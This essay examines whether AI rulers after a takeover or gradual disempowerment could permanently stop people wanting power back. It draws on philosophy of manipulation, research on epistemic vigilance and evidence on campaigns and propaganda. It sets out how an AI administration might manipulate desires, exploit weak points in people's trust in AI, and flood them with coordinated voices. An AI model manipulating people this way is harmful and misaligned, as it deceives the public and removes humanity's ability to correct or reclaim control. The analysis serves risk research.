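# Limits of persuasion and whether human desires can be durably engineered

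## The question and the ideas it needs

The limits of persuasion are limits on how much communication can change what people believe, feel and want, how many people it can change, and how long the changes last. Psychologists, historians and political scientists have mostly studied these limits with advertisers, political parties, churches and dictators in mind. The subject now also matters in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, because some of the bad outcomes discussed there would last much longer if people stopped wanting to end them.

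Suppose AI systems, or a small group of people who command them, hold power over humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it, and allows that this could happen amid material prosperity. The takeover may have been sudden, or it may have happened as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. In that account, firms, states and audiences gradually hand work and judgment to machines that do it better or more cheaply, until institutions no longer depend on people and stop answering to them. Suppose also that people could still regain power if enough of them wanted it back and acted on that wish. Could the rulers prevent this by making people stop wanting it?

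The question assumes that the rulers depend, at least a little, on people not trying to revolt. If they can crush any revolt by force, human desires make no difference to the outcome.

### Where the scenario sits among dystopias

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) describes three kinds of existential catastrophe, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. They lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In chapter 5, Ord divides these dystopias by "whether they are desired by the people who live in them". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes this passage.

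An entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains the division. In an enforced dystopia, some inhabitants want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement, but it survives because nobody can safely be the first to stop. The entry uses a hypothetical example from the blogger Scott Alexander: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill whoever breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but complies. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants want to keep what they have, although it is worth very little compared with what they gave up. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, gives the example of a society that lets disease spread unchecked because its members think treatment is immoral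 or unnatural.

Our question concerns the desired kind of dystopia. The people who refuse medicine may have come to their creed without anyone designing it for them, but here the rulers would produce the desire on purpose, turning an enforced dystopia into a desired one. In an interview with Fitch, Ord remarked that societies learn from political error because people see how bad things have become and "develop a strong desire to move to something better". Rulers might want to remove that desire because society would then lose its usual means of correcting such errors.

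Whether a contented population without power has suffered a catastrophe is a moral question, and people will answer it differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) includes a separate premise that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. The argument below doesn't need that premise because it concerns only whether such an outcome could happen.

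### The argument

Set out in steps, the case that changed desires could make the loss of power permanent looks like this:

1. **Capability.** An AI system can change what people want, and not only what they say.
2. **Reach.** It can do this to nearly everyone who could act.
3. **Durability.** The change lasts, also in people born later.
4. **No rival.** No other influence undoes it.

Conclusion: nobody able to regain power will try.

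Premise 1 excludes a population that has only learned to hide its desire for power. Social scientists use the term "preference falsification" for cases where social or political pressure leads people to publicly profess desires or opinions they do not hold. Such people still want power, and they can begin to show it as soon as the pressure lifts.

The "nearly everyone" in premise 2 is a hard standard to meet. An influence that worked on 99 per cent of eight billion people would still miss 80 million. The conclusion therefore follows only if we also assume that the people the influence misses are too few, too scattered or too closely watched to succeed. How few they must be depends on how the exit works.

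In the passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord counts a regime as an existential catastrophe if it shuts off almost all of humanity's potential for a worthy future. The regime need not last millions of years or be impossible to break. Ord calls a dystopia that ends with humanity's chances intact a "dark age", so a change in people's desires that wore off after thirty years, with nothing else lost, would not meet his standard. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, beyond whatever shows that the harm was severe or long.

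People born later complicate the question, because nobody has to talk them out of desires they never formed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. A ruler who controlled upbringing might find the second generation easier to shape than the first, or might find that the children want what their grandparents wanted.

Premise 4 covers every influence that works against the persuasion, including rival AI systems, foreign broadcasts, parents, old books and daily experience. The economist Bryan Caplan, as summarised by 80,000 Hours, thinks past totalitarian regimes softened partly because news arrived of how much better people lived elsewhere. Under a single world regime, no such news could arrive because there would be no outside societies.

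Since the argument needs all four premises, modest doubts about each add up. Suppose premise 1 has a probability of 80 per cent, and each later premise has a probability of 80 per cent if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration, but they show why someone can find every premise fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

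Sceptics answer that people are hard to talk out of what matters to them because, as the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues, they check what others tell them before accepting it. Others worry that in a world full of persuasive AI systems, perhaps more persuasive than any human, people's beliefs could become "almost entirely determined by which AI systems they interact with most" (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025), and that their desires could be determined the same way.

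### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion

Suppose the AI administration governs under a charter with a recall clause. If enough citizens demand a recall vote and the administration loses, it must hand power back. One voter has decided to sign the demand, and the administration would like her not to.

It could argue her out of signing by showing her the budget and the hospital waiting lists, which she can check, and making the case that human ministers did worse. She would then think it over and change her mind. It could trick her with a forged letter in which the organisers of the recall plan to seize her pension. Or it could frighten her by letting her know that people who sign lose their flats. She doesn't sign in any of the three cases, so an observer who only counted signatures could not tell them apart.

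Persuasion means changing what someone believes, feels or wants by communicating with them, without force or payment. This broad definition includes both the forged letter and the budget. Philosophers who contrast persuasion with manipulation usually mean *rational* persuasion, which works by giving people reasons they can inspect. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions.

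The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes between the last two in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). He writes that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The threat to the voter's flat changed the consequences of signing but left her reasoning intact, whereas the forged letter distorted only her reasoning.

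An appeal to fear, though, can be a reason, a deception or a threat. Suppose an administration warns a voter that if the recall succeeds, the hospitals will close. If that is true and she can check it, the administration has given her a reason. If the administration made it up, it has deceived her. If the hospitals would close because the administration intends to close them in revenge, the same warning is a threat.

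Manipulation is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and describes cases that don't fit each one neatly. A teenager who openly nags for a new phone deceives nobody, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may influence people through emotion without adding information, but they don't seem manipulative. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews attempts to define manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea.

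The dispute matters less here than it would in ethics, because premise 1 leaves the method open. A fair argument that removed the wish for power would close the exit just as a lie would. But the method may well affect how long the result lasts. The voter who believed the letter can find out that it was forged. The voter who feared for her flat will sign once the threat is gone, since she never stopped wanting the recall. The voter who heard a sound argument has no deception to discover, so honest persuasion could be the most durable kind where a sound argument exists.

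The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes everyday manipulation from what it calls global manipulation, the reprogramming of most of a person's mental states. Writers on free will imagine this happening through brainwashing or direct engineering of the brain. The argument requires something in between, a change in only one desire, but a deeper change than a guilt trip that works for an afternoon can produce.

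### Belief, attitude, desire

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants can disempower their users, distinguishes between distorting a person's beliefs and distorting their values. An assistant might distort a belief by leading someone to think that a piece of land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. It might distort a value by pressing the person into the view that human economic needs should override environmental protection. The paper treats acting against one's own values as a further kind of harm.

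A belief is what someone takes to be true. An attitude is how favourably someone rates a claim, a policy or a person, and researchers usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 100. A desire is what someone wants and will act to get. The three often occur together, but not always. Our voter may believe that the administration is incompetent, rate the recall at 80 out of 100, and still never get round to signing.

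Changing a belief sometimes changes a desire. If she wants the recall only because she thinks the hospitals are badly run, evidence that they are well run will remove that desire for as long as she believes it. But she may want people to govern themselves even if they do it badly. Evidence about hospitals wouldn't change that desire, and it is much less clear what would. Much of the disagreement over premise 1 is about which of these two kinds of desire the desire for power is, and in how many people.

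### How to measure a persuasive effect

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomised experiment. In an invented example, a researcher recruits 2,000 voters, and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 to each of two groups. One group spends ten minutes with an AI system that argues against the recall. The comparison group spends ten minutes talking about gardening with the same system. Everyone then rates their agreement with the statement "there should be a recall vote" from 0 to 100. The comparison group averages 62 and the group that heard the argument averages 54, so the persuasive effect is 8 points against the recall.

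Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics, stubbornness and traits the researcher did not measure, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. The comparison group also lets the researcher separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the news. Suppose both groups began at 58, a scandal that week raised everybody's support by 4, and the argument lowered it by 8. A researcher who looked only at the people who heard the argument would see a fall from 58 to 54 and report half the true effect.

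The lottery can still, by chance, put more people with high ratings in one group than in the other. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30 points and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000, or about 1.3 points. For an estimated effect of 8 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 5.4 to 10.6. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would be 6 points, and the researcher could not confidently tell an effect of 8 from no effect.

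The argument needs two more quantities, retention and reach. Retention is the share of the initial effect that is still measurable later. If the averages after a month are 61 and 58, then 3 of the 8 points remain and retention is 38 per cent. Reach is the share of the intended audience that receives a message and attends to it. Everyone in the experiment did, because the researcher paid them to. If a quarter of the electorate would listen and respond as the volunteers did, the average shift across all voters would be 2 points at first and about three quarters of a point after a month.

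An average drop of eight points could also mean that all 1,000 people dropped by 8, or that 100 dropped by 80 and 900 did not change. And a rating records an attitude, which takes no effort to express. To measure desire, a researcher would have to give people something to do, such as signing a real petition that takes some effort to sign. Suppose 40 per cent of the comparison group sign it, and 34 per cent of those who heard the argument. The AI system has then reduced support for the recall by six signatures per hundred voters, but 34 per hundred still want the vote enough to act.

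## Open vigilance: why people may be hard to fool

To talk voters out of a recall, an administration has to get past the ways they check what they hear. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for such checking, which evolved alongside the ability to communicate. Mercier, one of the paper's seven authors, later made the idea central to his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he called it open vigilance. He emphasises "open" because, as he told 80,000 Hours in an interview, the mechanisms mainly help people accept more from others, since someone who can check a claim can safely listen to it.

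### Why listening has to pay

The theory starts from an argument about animals that the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In Mercier's version, senders and receivers must both benefit from a signal on average. Otherwise senders would evolve to stop sending it, or receivers would evolve to stop responding, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight. Humans still listen to each other, so listening must have benefited them on average.

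Listeners can benefit from communication on average even when a good deal of deception succeeds. Suppose a listener gains 1 unit from a true message and loses 10 from a false one that she believes. If a share *f* of the messages she believes is false, she benefits from listening as long as 10*f* is less than 1 − *f*, or *f* is below one in eleven. Vigilance only has to keep the share below that threshold.

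Enemies can communicate on these terms. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which only a fit animal can do, so the dogs learn that a chase would probably fail. A foetus has no honest way to show its mother how much food it needs, so both produce large amounts of hormones as they compete over resources, without conveying any information.

According to Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) argued in *Animal signals* that they expected an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers when interests conflict, and quiet signals that take little effort when interests coincide. They also thought that an animal good at reading others gives a manipulator "a key" to its own nervous system.

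Mercier thinks the arms race is the wrong model for humans because it assumes that our ancestors began gullible and slowly grew suspicious. Chimpanzees usually ignore someone who points to help them find something. If the ancestor we share with them was similar, humans began with near-total distrust and came to accept far more. This history predicts that listeners too overwhelmed to check what they are told will fall back on ignoring people rather than believing them.

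Mercier admits that nobody knows exactly how our ancestors communicated. Even if his argument holds for the past, a mind that coped with neighbours may not cope with mass media, just as a taste for sugar served people well until they had supermarkets. He accepts the comparison but finds it reassuring because, he says, even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent. In his view, people today more often err by rejecting what is true, as when they refuse vaccines even though they have all heard the correct account somewhere.

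### Two messages and four checks

Our voter might receive two messages in the same week. A neighbour who works as a nurse tells her that the wait for a hip operation has fallen from nine months to three since the AI administration took over. On a poster, the administration announces that people are freer when they no longer vote.

The voter compares each message with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues argue that this takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. The check is imperfect because only a few of those beliefs come to mind. The nurse's news fits, since the voter's aunt had hip surgery in the spring. The poster clashes with nearly everything the voter thinks about freedom. When a claim clashes with a belief, she can reject the claim, or correct the belief if she holds it weakly and the source has authority. If she is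 confident of both the source and the belief, she has to give up either her trust in the source or the belief.

A good argument can persuade people of something that clashes with what they already believe. In laboratory studies, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a trick problem in logic or mathematics change their minds quite easily once someone shows them why it is wrong. Mercier gives the example of Gödel's proof that the logical foundations Russell and Hilbert had sought for mathematics were impossible. He says both men accepted it at once, but Hilbert wrote in 1934 that Gödel's results had not defeated his programme. Political disputes can't be settled by proofs of this kind. The nurse can still explain that the hospital now fills cancelled appointments the same day, which a poster has no room to do.

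The voter also asks herself who is likely to know. The nurse sees the waiting list every morning. The administration may have data on the happiness of millions of people, but the voter can't tell whether it has interpreted that data correctly.

Finally, people consider a speaker's incentives. Mercier points out that nobody believes even a brother who advises them to fold at poker, because his gain is their loss. Over the long run, though, relatives and friends have a lot to lose by lying. The nurse gains nothing from her story and would damage a friendship if it were false, whereas the administration stays in office if people believe its poster. On the whole, people seem to weigh motives well. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a model of optimal reasoning best described how people use advice, but also a later study in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who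 misled them by implication.

A simpler experiment shows that people are cautious even when nobody has a reason to lie. Researchers ask someone to guess a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, then show them the guess of another person who knows about as much. People move only about a third of the way toward the other guess, although averaging the two would be sensible. Someone who guessed 5,000 miles and saw 3,000 would end up near 4,330. If the two can talk, the one who knows more tends to have more influence.

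People therefore believe the nurse but not the poster. But open vigilance only screens out bad reasons, so it won't stop the administration from persuading people if it has good reasons or can find enough true facts that favour it.

### What kind of belief does acquiescence need?

Mercier concedes that people profess very strange things, and he explains this by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them directly. A man whose wife says she will be home tonight plans his evening around it. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently and still hardly act on them. For example, an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents is frightened and keeps quiet, or contacts a journalist anonymously, whereas someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September tells everyone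 and shows no fear of the CIA.

Rulers who wanted people to inform on their neighbours would need those people to hold intuitive beliefs. Acquiescence only requires that people don't sign, and a reflective belief that the machines govern well on everyone's behalf might be enough for that, as long as nothing in daily life gives them a reason to sign.

Reflective beliefs are also easier to instill. Mercier says people are less vigilant about beliefs that don't matter to them in practice. He also broadly agrees with Caplan that voters have little reason to study policy, since a single vote almost never decides an election. People are therefore least vigilant about the kind of belief the rulers would need.

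The rulers still face a difficulty, because a reflective belief leaves intuitive ones in place. A woman who has waited nine months in pain knows that she has, whatever she says about the administration. Sperber and colleagues suggest that members of a group often go along with its accepted views without any clear commitment to their truth. They might stop going along as soon as other people stopped professing those views, and premise 3, durability, would then fail. In a comfortable society with few grievances, however, that might not happen for a long time. The wish for self-government may itself be reflective in many people, who hold it sincerely but seldom act on it.

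### Do people believe first and doubt later?

If people ignore others by default when overwhelmed, then tired or distracted listeners should change their minds less. Mercier argues that they do, and cites the failure to convert exhausted prisoners in the Korean War as evidence. The essay *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* notes that psychologists more often treat inattention as a reason people believe foolish things.

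The best-known evidence against Mercier comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In the early 1990s, he and his colleagues told participants that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. On some trials, the experimenters distracted them as they were taking in the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants later tended to remember false sentences from those trials as true. Gilbert had predicted this, on the theory that people accept whatever they understand and need extra effort to reject it.

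Sperber and colleagues replied that the participants had no reason to spend effort on the sentences, because nothing useful follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but more often mistook true statements for false when they were implausible. The group developed this challenge to Gilbert in *Plausibility matters* (2022).

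The believe-first view still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people at first form beliefs without regard to what they already believe, and the paper *Belief* adds that people later reason from claims they accepted while distracted. Mandelbaum's claim is hard to reconcile with Vorms's results, or with evidence in Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, that readers slow down at claims that contradict their knowledge even when their task is to ignore the contradiction. On present evidence, keeping people distracted would help rulers mainly with plausible claims and would do little for a poster against voting.

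The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes a different default in his truth-default theory. He argues that people usually presume others are honest and don't consider deception until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive or a contradicting fact. This works because most people tell the truth most of the time. Suppose a listener believes 90 per cent of true statements and 60 per cent of lies. If one statement in twenty is a lie, she judges about 87 per cent correctly. If half are lies, the figure falls to 65 per cent, although she is no more gullible than before. Rulers who supplied much of what people heard could make lies that common.

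Sperber and colleagues agree that people are bad at spotting liars from their behaviour, even after training. But they question whether anyone could notice the circumstances that call for suspicion without already being vigilant. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide but still pay slight attention to everybody's path. Since Levine also accepts that some circumstances trigger suspicion, the disagreement is partly about whether to call that slight attention vigilance. Both theories imply the same tactic for rulers, which is to avoid giving people a reason to doubt.

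Repetition might get a lie past people's checks even when the lie isn't especially convincing. People rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, probably because it is easier to process and they take that ease as a sign of truth. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, cites experiments in which ease of processing swayed people's judgments even when they knew better, and in which explicit warnings didn't remove the effect. However, making a statement seem truer is still far from changing what someone wants.

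Listeners who are merely cautious worry too little when many apparent speakers repeat a claim. Mercier himself sees a consistent weakness here, because people often fail to notice that several voices got their information from one source. If our voter moved a third of the remaining distance towards each of five advisers in turn, she would cover about 87 per cent of the gap between her view and theirs. That would be reasonable if the five had judged independently, but not if one administration wrote all five opinions. Mercier takes some comfort from experiments on such chains of influence, in which some stubborn people always ignore the others and break the chain. But an administration that ran the accounts itself could exclude such people.

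### Deceivers who prosper

In a *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, Buckner accepts that ordinary people are not gullible, but denies that this makes deception rare or unprofitable. Buckner uses Mercier's own stories as evidence against him. In one, the young Mercier gave twenty euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. Mercier explains that trusting the man followed naturally from accepting that he was a doctor, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face. Buckner replies that every society has such conventions and people willing to exploit them.

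Buckner's larger examples are elites who rely on secrets. In West Africa, Mande blacksmith clans work hard to maintain a widespread belief in their dangerous spiritual power, and they usually believe in it themselves. He also cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh's account of shamans, who compete to convince observers that they can influence uncontrollable events. Buckner concludes that vigilant audiences have led deceivers to put on better performances.

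Mercier's discussion of bloodletting suggests part of a reply. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most without ever hearing of Galen. He and other ancient physicians are usually said to have persuaded Europe to adopt the treatment, but people already found it intuitive, and learned men supplied theories to justify it. Perhaps shamans, too, mostly offer what people already want.

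This doesn't refute Buckner's point, since a deceiver can gain a lot by exploiting what people already want. But what an AI administration could achieve would depend partly on people's existing inclinations. It could probably exploit a liking for comfort or a fear of disorder. Removing people's wish to govern themselves would be harder if that wish is as intuitive as the urge to treat a fever.

### When the speaker is a machine

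In early 2024, Mercier gave 80,000 Hours his forecasts about AI, warning that he knew a lot about misinformation but little about language models. He wasn't worried, because the internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so persuasion is limited by attention rather than by the supply of articles. An opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars to commission, and finding readers for it costs far more. He also didn't expect better prose to make much difference, because the gap between an untrained writer and a good journalist is already wider than any possible gap between that journalist and the best possible model.

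Mercier thought that if AI did add something to persuasion, it would be personalised argument. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, would presumably persuade many more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. But Mercier doubted that this would scale, because people lack the time and because an argument made for one person is hard to pass on to friends.

Getting people's attention looks like less of an obstacle now that they start the conversations themselves. Kubsch describes members of the public asking AI systems whether a diet works or how to fit solar panels, and nobody had to buy their attention. Mercier's optimism also depends on freedom of the press. He expects reliable newspapers to survive as long as some people want the truth and governments let others supply it. A hostile AI administration might not allow this. Mercier grants that for people with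 little interest in the news, a state needs only one official channel that they would watch anyway.

The main gap in the theory is that people developed these checks for human speakers. Maynard argues that AI systems have "honest non-signals", real features that carry none of the information they would carry in a person. A human who talks fluently about tax law has probably studied it, but a language model is equally fluent when it is wrong. A human who helps patiently for an hour probably cares, whereas patience takes a machine almost no effort. People discount advertisements because they can see what the seller wants. They have no such reason to discount what an assistant says if they see no motive, even if the company or government behind it has one.

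Each of the four checks has a weak point when the speaker is an AI system. The system can choose claims that fit what the listener already believes. It can also produce facts faster than she can look them up, and even true facts can mislead when they are selected to do so. It is competent in many fields, which makes it hard to notice where its competence ends. On incentives, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites evidence that people are unevenly vigilant towards AI, partly depending on how neutral it seems, and suggests that distrust of other people pushes them towards AI.

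Maynard offers this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and he expects it to hold less well where people have been warned, know the subject, compare sources or face a high-stakes decision. People also learn much of their vigilance. They grew wary of advertising over the twentieth century and might grow wary of AI too. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford expects people to trust the models less if made-up facts corrupt them. But people can learn only from mistakes they notice, and Maynard thinks they miss many of an AI system's errors.

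In the recall campaign, the administration's motive is obvious, so voters are still likely to distrust a message sent under its own name. The theory is much less reassuring about an assistant that has helped a voter with her diet and solar panels for years, if she asks it whether the recall is worth the trouble.

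## Mass persuasion: what campaigns, advertising and propaganda achieve

Posters, radio and television carried the same message to millions of people long before AI assistants existed. Mercier thinks mass persuasion is very hard. People can't argue back at a broadcast, so they mostly ignore the parts they disagree with. Some political thinkers, however, have credited such messages with the result our administration wants. As Mercier told 80,000 Hours, writers on the left have argued that oppressed people fail to rise up only because they have absorbed the ideology of the classes that rule them.

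### Campaigns at the door

Some of the best evidence comes from American election campaigns that choose at random whom to contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing studies with nine new ones, most of them randomised. In the new experiments, a canvassing organisation recruited voters to an online survey covering many subjects. Its canvassers then visited their homes and gave whoever answered the door either the case for a candidate or a placebo message. Later surveys compared the two groups.

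Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that campaign contact in general elections has zero effect on how people vote. In the existing studies, contact during the last two months of a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it moved one in 175. For personal contact alone, with the new studies included, the average was 0.58 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.66.

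Bad canvassing doesn't explain this, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Campaigns on ballot measures also moved votes, by an average of 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman think persuasion is harder in general elections because most people can rely on the party label to decide how to vote, and by the final weeks they have already heard all the arguments they are likely to remember. Contact many months earlier often worked, but where researchers checked again, the effect had disappeared by election day.

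There were a few exceptions close to election day. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of them did not know that their Republican senator supported abortion rights only inconsistently, and a letter telling them so moved their votes by about 4 points. In North Carolina in 2016, flyers against the governor seemed to win over black voters and put off white ones. The organisation learned this only by running an experiment, after which it dropped many white voters from its lists. Few campaigns can afford to search for persuadable people like this, but it would be much cheaper for a government that could test messages on its whole population every day.

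### Advertisements for candidates and for soup

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a new sample of Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked participants for their opinions of the candidates.

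An advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The participants had all agreed to watch, so poor reach does not explain the small effects.

Coppock and colleagues found little difference in the advertisements' effects by party, state, tone or date. This suggests that the small average does not hide large effects that cancel out, with an advertisement attracting some viewers and repelling others. They also show how selective publication could have led researchers to believe otherwise. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on ratings, readers would have seen one large success and three failures, and would probably have invented theories to explain the success.

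Their experiments measure the effect of one more advertisement during a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Ten advertisements would move the vote by 7 points if they had ten times the effect of one, but nobody knows whether they do. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field test closer to a real campaign, with online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times. They too found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

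Television advertising for groceries also usually has little effect on sales. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 American brands of packaged goods. Television stations sell most of their slots in advance and in bulk, so the amount of advertising a city sees for a given brand in a given week is partly accidental. The researchers used this accidental variation to estimate each brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise, now and later, when advertising rises by 1 per cent. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its television advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was not statistically different from zero.

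Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, about ten times that median. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that studies with large effects were more likely to be published. They also calculate that for more than 80 per cent of brands, the last dollars spent on advertising lost money. Managers may keep spending because they trust poor analyses, or because showing that the advertising doesn't pay would hurt their careers. The same could be true of officials in a propaganda ministry, so the amount of propaganda a state produces is weak evidence that it works.

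### The persuasion rate

These results are hard to compare. A leaflet that raises turnout by 1 point may have failed with nearly everyone, or it may have worked very well on the few who read it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, put studies on a common footing with the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already convinced:

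persuasion rate = change in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure ÷ share not already persuaded

Suppose a party's vote share is 1 point higher in towns that receive its television channel. The share of people who watch the channel is 25 points higher there, and half the audience already supported the party. The persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 8 per cent. So a difference of only 1 point in the election result can mean that the channel won over about one in twelve of the viewers who did not already support the party.

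The table gives some of the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow report.

| Message | Outcome | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Free subscription to the *Washington Post*, 2005 | Reported votes for the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia | about 20% |
| Arrival of Fox News on local cable, 1996–2000 | Republican share of the presidential vote | 11.6% |
| Access to an independent television channel in Russia, 1999 | Vote for parties opposed to Putin | 7.7% |
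| Surprising endorsement of Al Gore by a Denver newspaper, 2000 | Stated support for Gore | 6.5% |
| Expected endorsement of Gore by the *New York Times*, 2000 | Stated support for Gore | 2.0% |

*Persuasion* warns that the persuasion rate is an average that depends on the message, the audience and what people believed beforehand, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another. According to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual formula often overstates the share of people whom the message caused to act. The rate also depends heavily on who counts as having received the message, as the case of Fox News shows.

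### What a new channel did

Fox News, a conservative American news channel, started in October 1996 and had to persuade cable companies one by one to carry it. By 2000 it was available in about a fifth of towns, often in one town but not the next. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it. Towns that later got Fox News had not been drifting towards the Republicans before it arrived, which makes it less likely that the channel went where conservatives already were.

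To turn this into a persuasion rate, DellaVigna and Kaplan had to decide who counted as a viewer. When they counted anyone who remembered watching in the past week, they estimated that the channel convinced 3 to 8 per cent of viewers who were not already voting Republican. When they counted only people whose diaries showed at least half an hour of continuous viewing, the estimate rose to 11 to 28 per cent, because the same number of votes was divided among fewer people.

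Some of the gain came from turnout, because Fox News seems to have brought out conservatives in Democratic districts who would otherwise not have voted. But Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox News hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed people's general politics as well as their view of George W. Bush. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the rough size of the effect with new data and found that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right.

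A channel that people watch for years appears to be more persuasive than a canvasser or a thirty-second advertisement. Even so, it did not persuade most of the viewers it might have won over.

### Propaganda under dictatorship

Fox News competed with other channels, but in Russia in 1999 NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and some areas could not receive it. A study by Enikolopov and colleagues, reviewed by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, found that parties opposed to Putin won about 17 per cent of the vote with access to NTV and 11 per cent without it. This 6-point difference is one measure of what a government can gain by keeping an independent channel off the air.

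*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015) compared places with good and poor access to radio. While the Weimar government controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. When Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, the Nazis took control of radio almost immediately, and it helped them in the campaign for the election five weeks later. Under the dictatorship, radio brought in new party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

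Broadcasts against Jews were most effective where anti-Semitism had a long history, and they backfired where it had historically been weak. Mercier would expect this, since the message worked on people already inclined to accept it.

Hitler's speeches seem to have won fewer votes than is commonly believed. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) compared areas he visited before elections with areas he did not, and found that his appearances made almost no difference. The one exception was the 1932 presidential run-off, which followed a short, intense and unusually one-sided campaign.

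During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for violence against the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in other, similar ones. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared how many people were later prosecuted in each group and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the violence, to the broadcasts. Much of the militia violence he attributes to RTLM apparently spread from person to person into neighbouring villages.

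Other researchers doubt that the station mattered so much. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, Straus (2007) had already examined the timing and reach of the broadcasts, interviewed perpetrators, and concluded that radio was not a primary cause of the genocide. Danning (2018) later questioned whether maps of where people could receive RTLM can support Yanagizawa-Drott's conclusion. Even by the higher estimate, about nine tenths of the violence had other causes.

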